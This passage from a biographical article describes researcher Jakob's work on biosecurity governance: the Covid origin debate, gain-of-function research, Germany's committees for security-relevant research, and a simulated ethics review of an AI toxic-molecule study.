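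The article begins with the origin of Covid-19. An international team sent by the WHO travelled to Wuhan in January 2021 and considered whether the virus had reached humans directly from bats, through another animal, through contaminated frozen food or through a laboratory accident. The team called an accident highly unlikely in its report, but the head of the WHO asked for further investigation. Jakob thought nobody could tell from the available information whether the outbreak was natural. She wanted independent investigators with extensive access and without the limits of the WHO's mandate. Knowing the origin would also help others judge the risks of similar research.

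She then turned to experiments that have a legitimate aim but could do great harm if someone misused the results or a pathogen escaped. In "gain-of-function" research, scientists give a pathogen new properties or strengthen existing ones, for example by making it spread more easily between people. Other scientists have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and synthesised a relative of the smallpox virus. Scientists often do such work to prepare for pandemics, but it may create a pathogen that could start one.

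Jakob did not describe this danger as imminent. Terrorists would face very high technical hurdles in making or modifying a pathogen. Stealing one from a laboratory might be more attractive, but such experiments usually take place under strict precautions, which also make an accident unlikely. Still, accidents with pathogens had happened repeatedly, and she thought the pandemic might lead to more such experiments. She suggested studying whether common international standards would help, and called for criteria for weighing an experiment's risks and benefits without unduly restricting science.

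The professional society of German virologists has defended gain-of-function research, arguing that it is important in almost all areas of virology and increases a pathogen's pandemic potential only in a few exceptional cases. This is compatible with Jakob's concern, which was about those few cases. It is harder to decide who should identify them, a task that Germany leaves largely to the scientists themselves.

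#### How the committees work

The Joint Committee arose from a dispute over influenza research. In 2011, news that two research teams had made the H5N1 virus transmissible through the air between ferrets caused alarm around the world. The DFG and the Leopoldina decided in 2014 to set up the committee, which first met in February 2015. They usually appoint 12 members from different disciplines for three-year terms. Jakob was still a member in December 2025, according to Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research*, alongside specialists in virology, chemistry, law, ethics and machine learning. The committee's mandate now runs until 2030.

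The Joint Committee monitors developments, advises the DFG and the Leopoldina, and supports the local ethics committees, known by the German abbreviation KEF. It does not normally decide on individual projects. In September 2024, at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies advised more than 300 research institutions, according to *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert 2024).

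Under the Joint Committee's model statutes, researchers should consult their KEF before starting a project with significant security risks. The most serious category is research "of concern", where others could misuse the results directly and do substantial harm. The KEF considers the likelihood and extent of possible harm, the aims of the researchers and their funders, and how close the work is to an application. It also asks what would be lost if nobody did the research. After a week to three months, it raises no objection, recommends conditions or advises against the project. The researchers remain responsible for the decision. The DFG asks applicants to attach the KEF's opinion if their university requires one.

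In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, KEFs reported discussing at least 124 cases, including 27 in biology and 25 in engineering. They advised against only nine projects outright. *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a presentation by the committee's co-chair (Lengauer, 2022), lists 66 approvals, 21 approvals with conditions and seven negative votes for the first 94 cases.

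The system began with a dangerous virus, yet the reasons for the negative votes include a scientist's military ties to an authoritarian regime, a sponsor with military connections, the lack of any civilian benefit and indirect support for oil and gas exploration. In 2022 and 2023, one KEF rejected an energy research project, which it considered plainly an arms cooperation, and another objected to Chinese partners who worked with their country's military. For research on pathogens in those two years, KEFs instead recommended that researchers submit risky results again before publication, work at a higher safety level than the authorities required, or avoid creating new variants.

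The survey figures only partly support Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's conclusion that research of concern is a rare exception in German universities and institutes. In the latest survey, 72 of 142 contact persons replied, and on average they rated the visibility of their KEF within their institution at less than 50 percent. KEFs see only the projects that someone brings to them, so a low number of cases may also mean that many researchers don't know whom to ask.

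#### A test with toxic molecules

In 2024, Jakob published "Applying Ethics in the Handling of Dual Use Research: The Case of Germany" in the journal *Research Ethics* with three colleagues from the committee, the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer, the chemist Florian Kraus and the computer scientist Thomas Lengauer. The article tries out the committee's guidance in a simulated KEF consultation. The committee had drawn up three sets of questions in 2020. The first helps researchers decide whether they need advice, the second guides the KEF's examination of the project, and the third guides its final assessment.

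Their test case was a 2022 study by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues. Drug developers use AI to predict which candidate substances are toxic, so that they can discard them. Urbina and colleagues showed that such software could also search for toxic substances. Within hours it identified thousands of highly toxic molecules, most of them largely unknown and some potentially usable as weapons. Someone would still have had to make them and test their stability and effect on the body.

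The case was well chosen, because the danger came from software with a peaceful medical purpose and no pathogen was involved. But the risk was already public when the four authors began. A simulation of this kind can show whether the questions help a KEF analyse a known problem, but not whether the developers of such software would have recognised the problem themselves and asked for advice.

### Reference works and teaching

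Jakob and Lentzos also wrote the chapters "Chemical, Biological and Health Security Threats" in the SIPRI yearbooks for 2022 and 2023. Jakob alone wrote the chapter on the BWC in the *Research Handbook on Arms Control Law* (2022), which her CBWNet colleague Marauhn co-edited.

Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, all at PRIF, wrote a unit on compliance and enforcement for the e-learning course of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (EUNPDC). It covers norms, institutions, courts and the role of the EU, with case studies. Students learn, for instance, that the UNSGM is not itself a means of enforcement, but governments can use its findings when deciding how to respond, according to EUNPDC's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*.

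In 2023–24 Jakob was a mentor in a programme for young women in non-proliferation and disarmament, run by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the International Affairs Institute in Italy. She has also served as deputy equal opportunities officer at PRIF.
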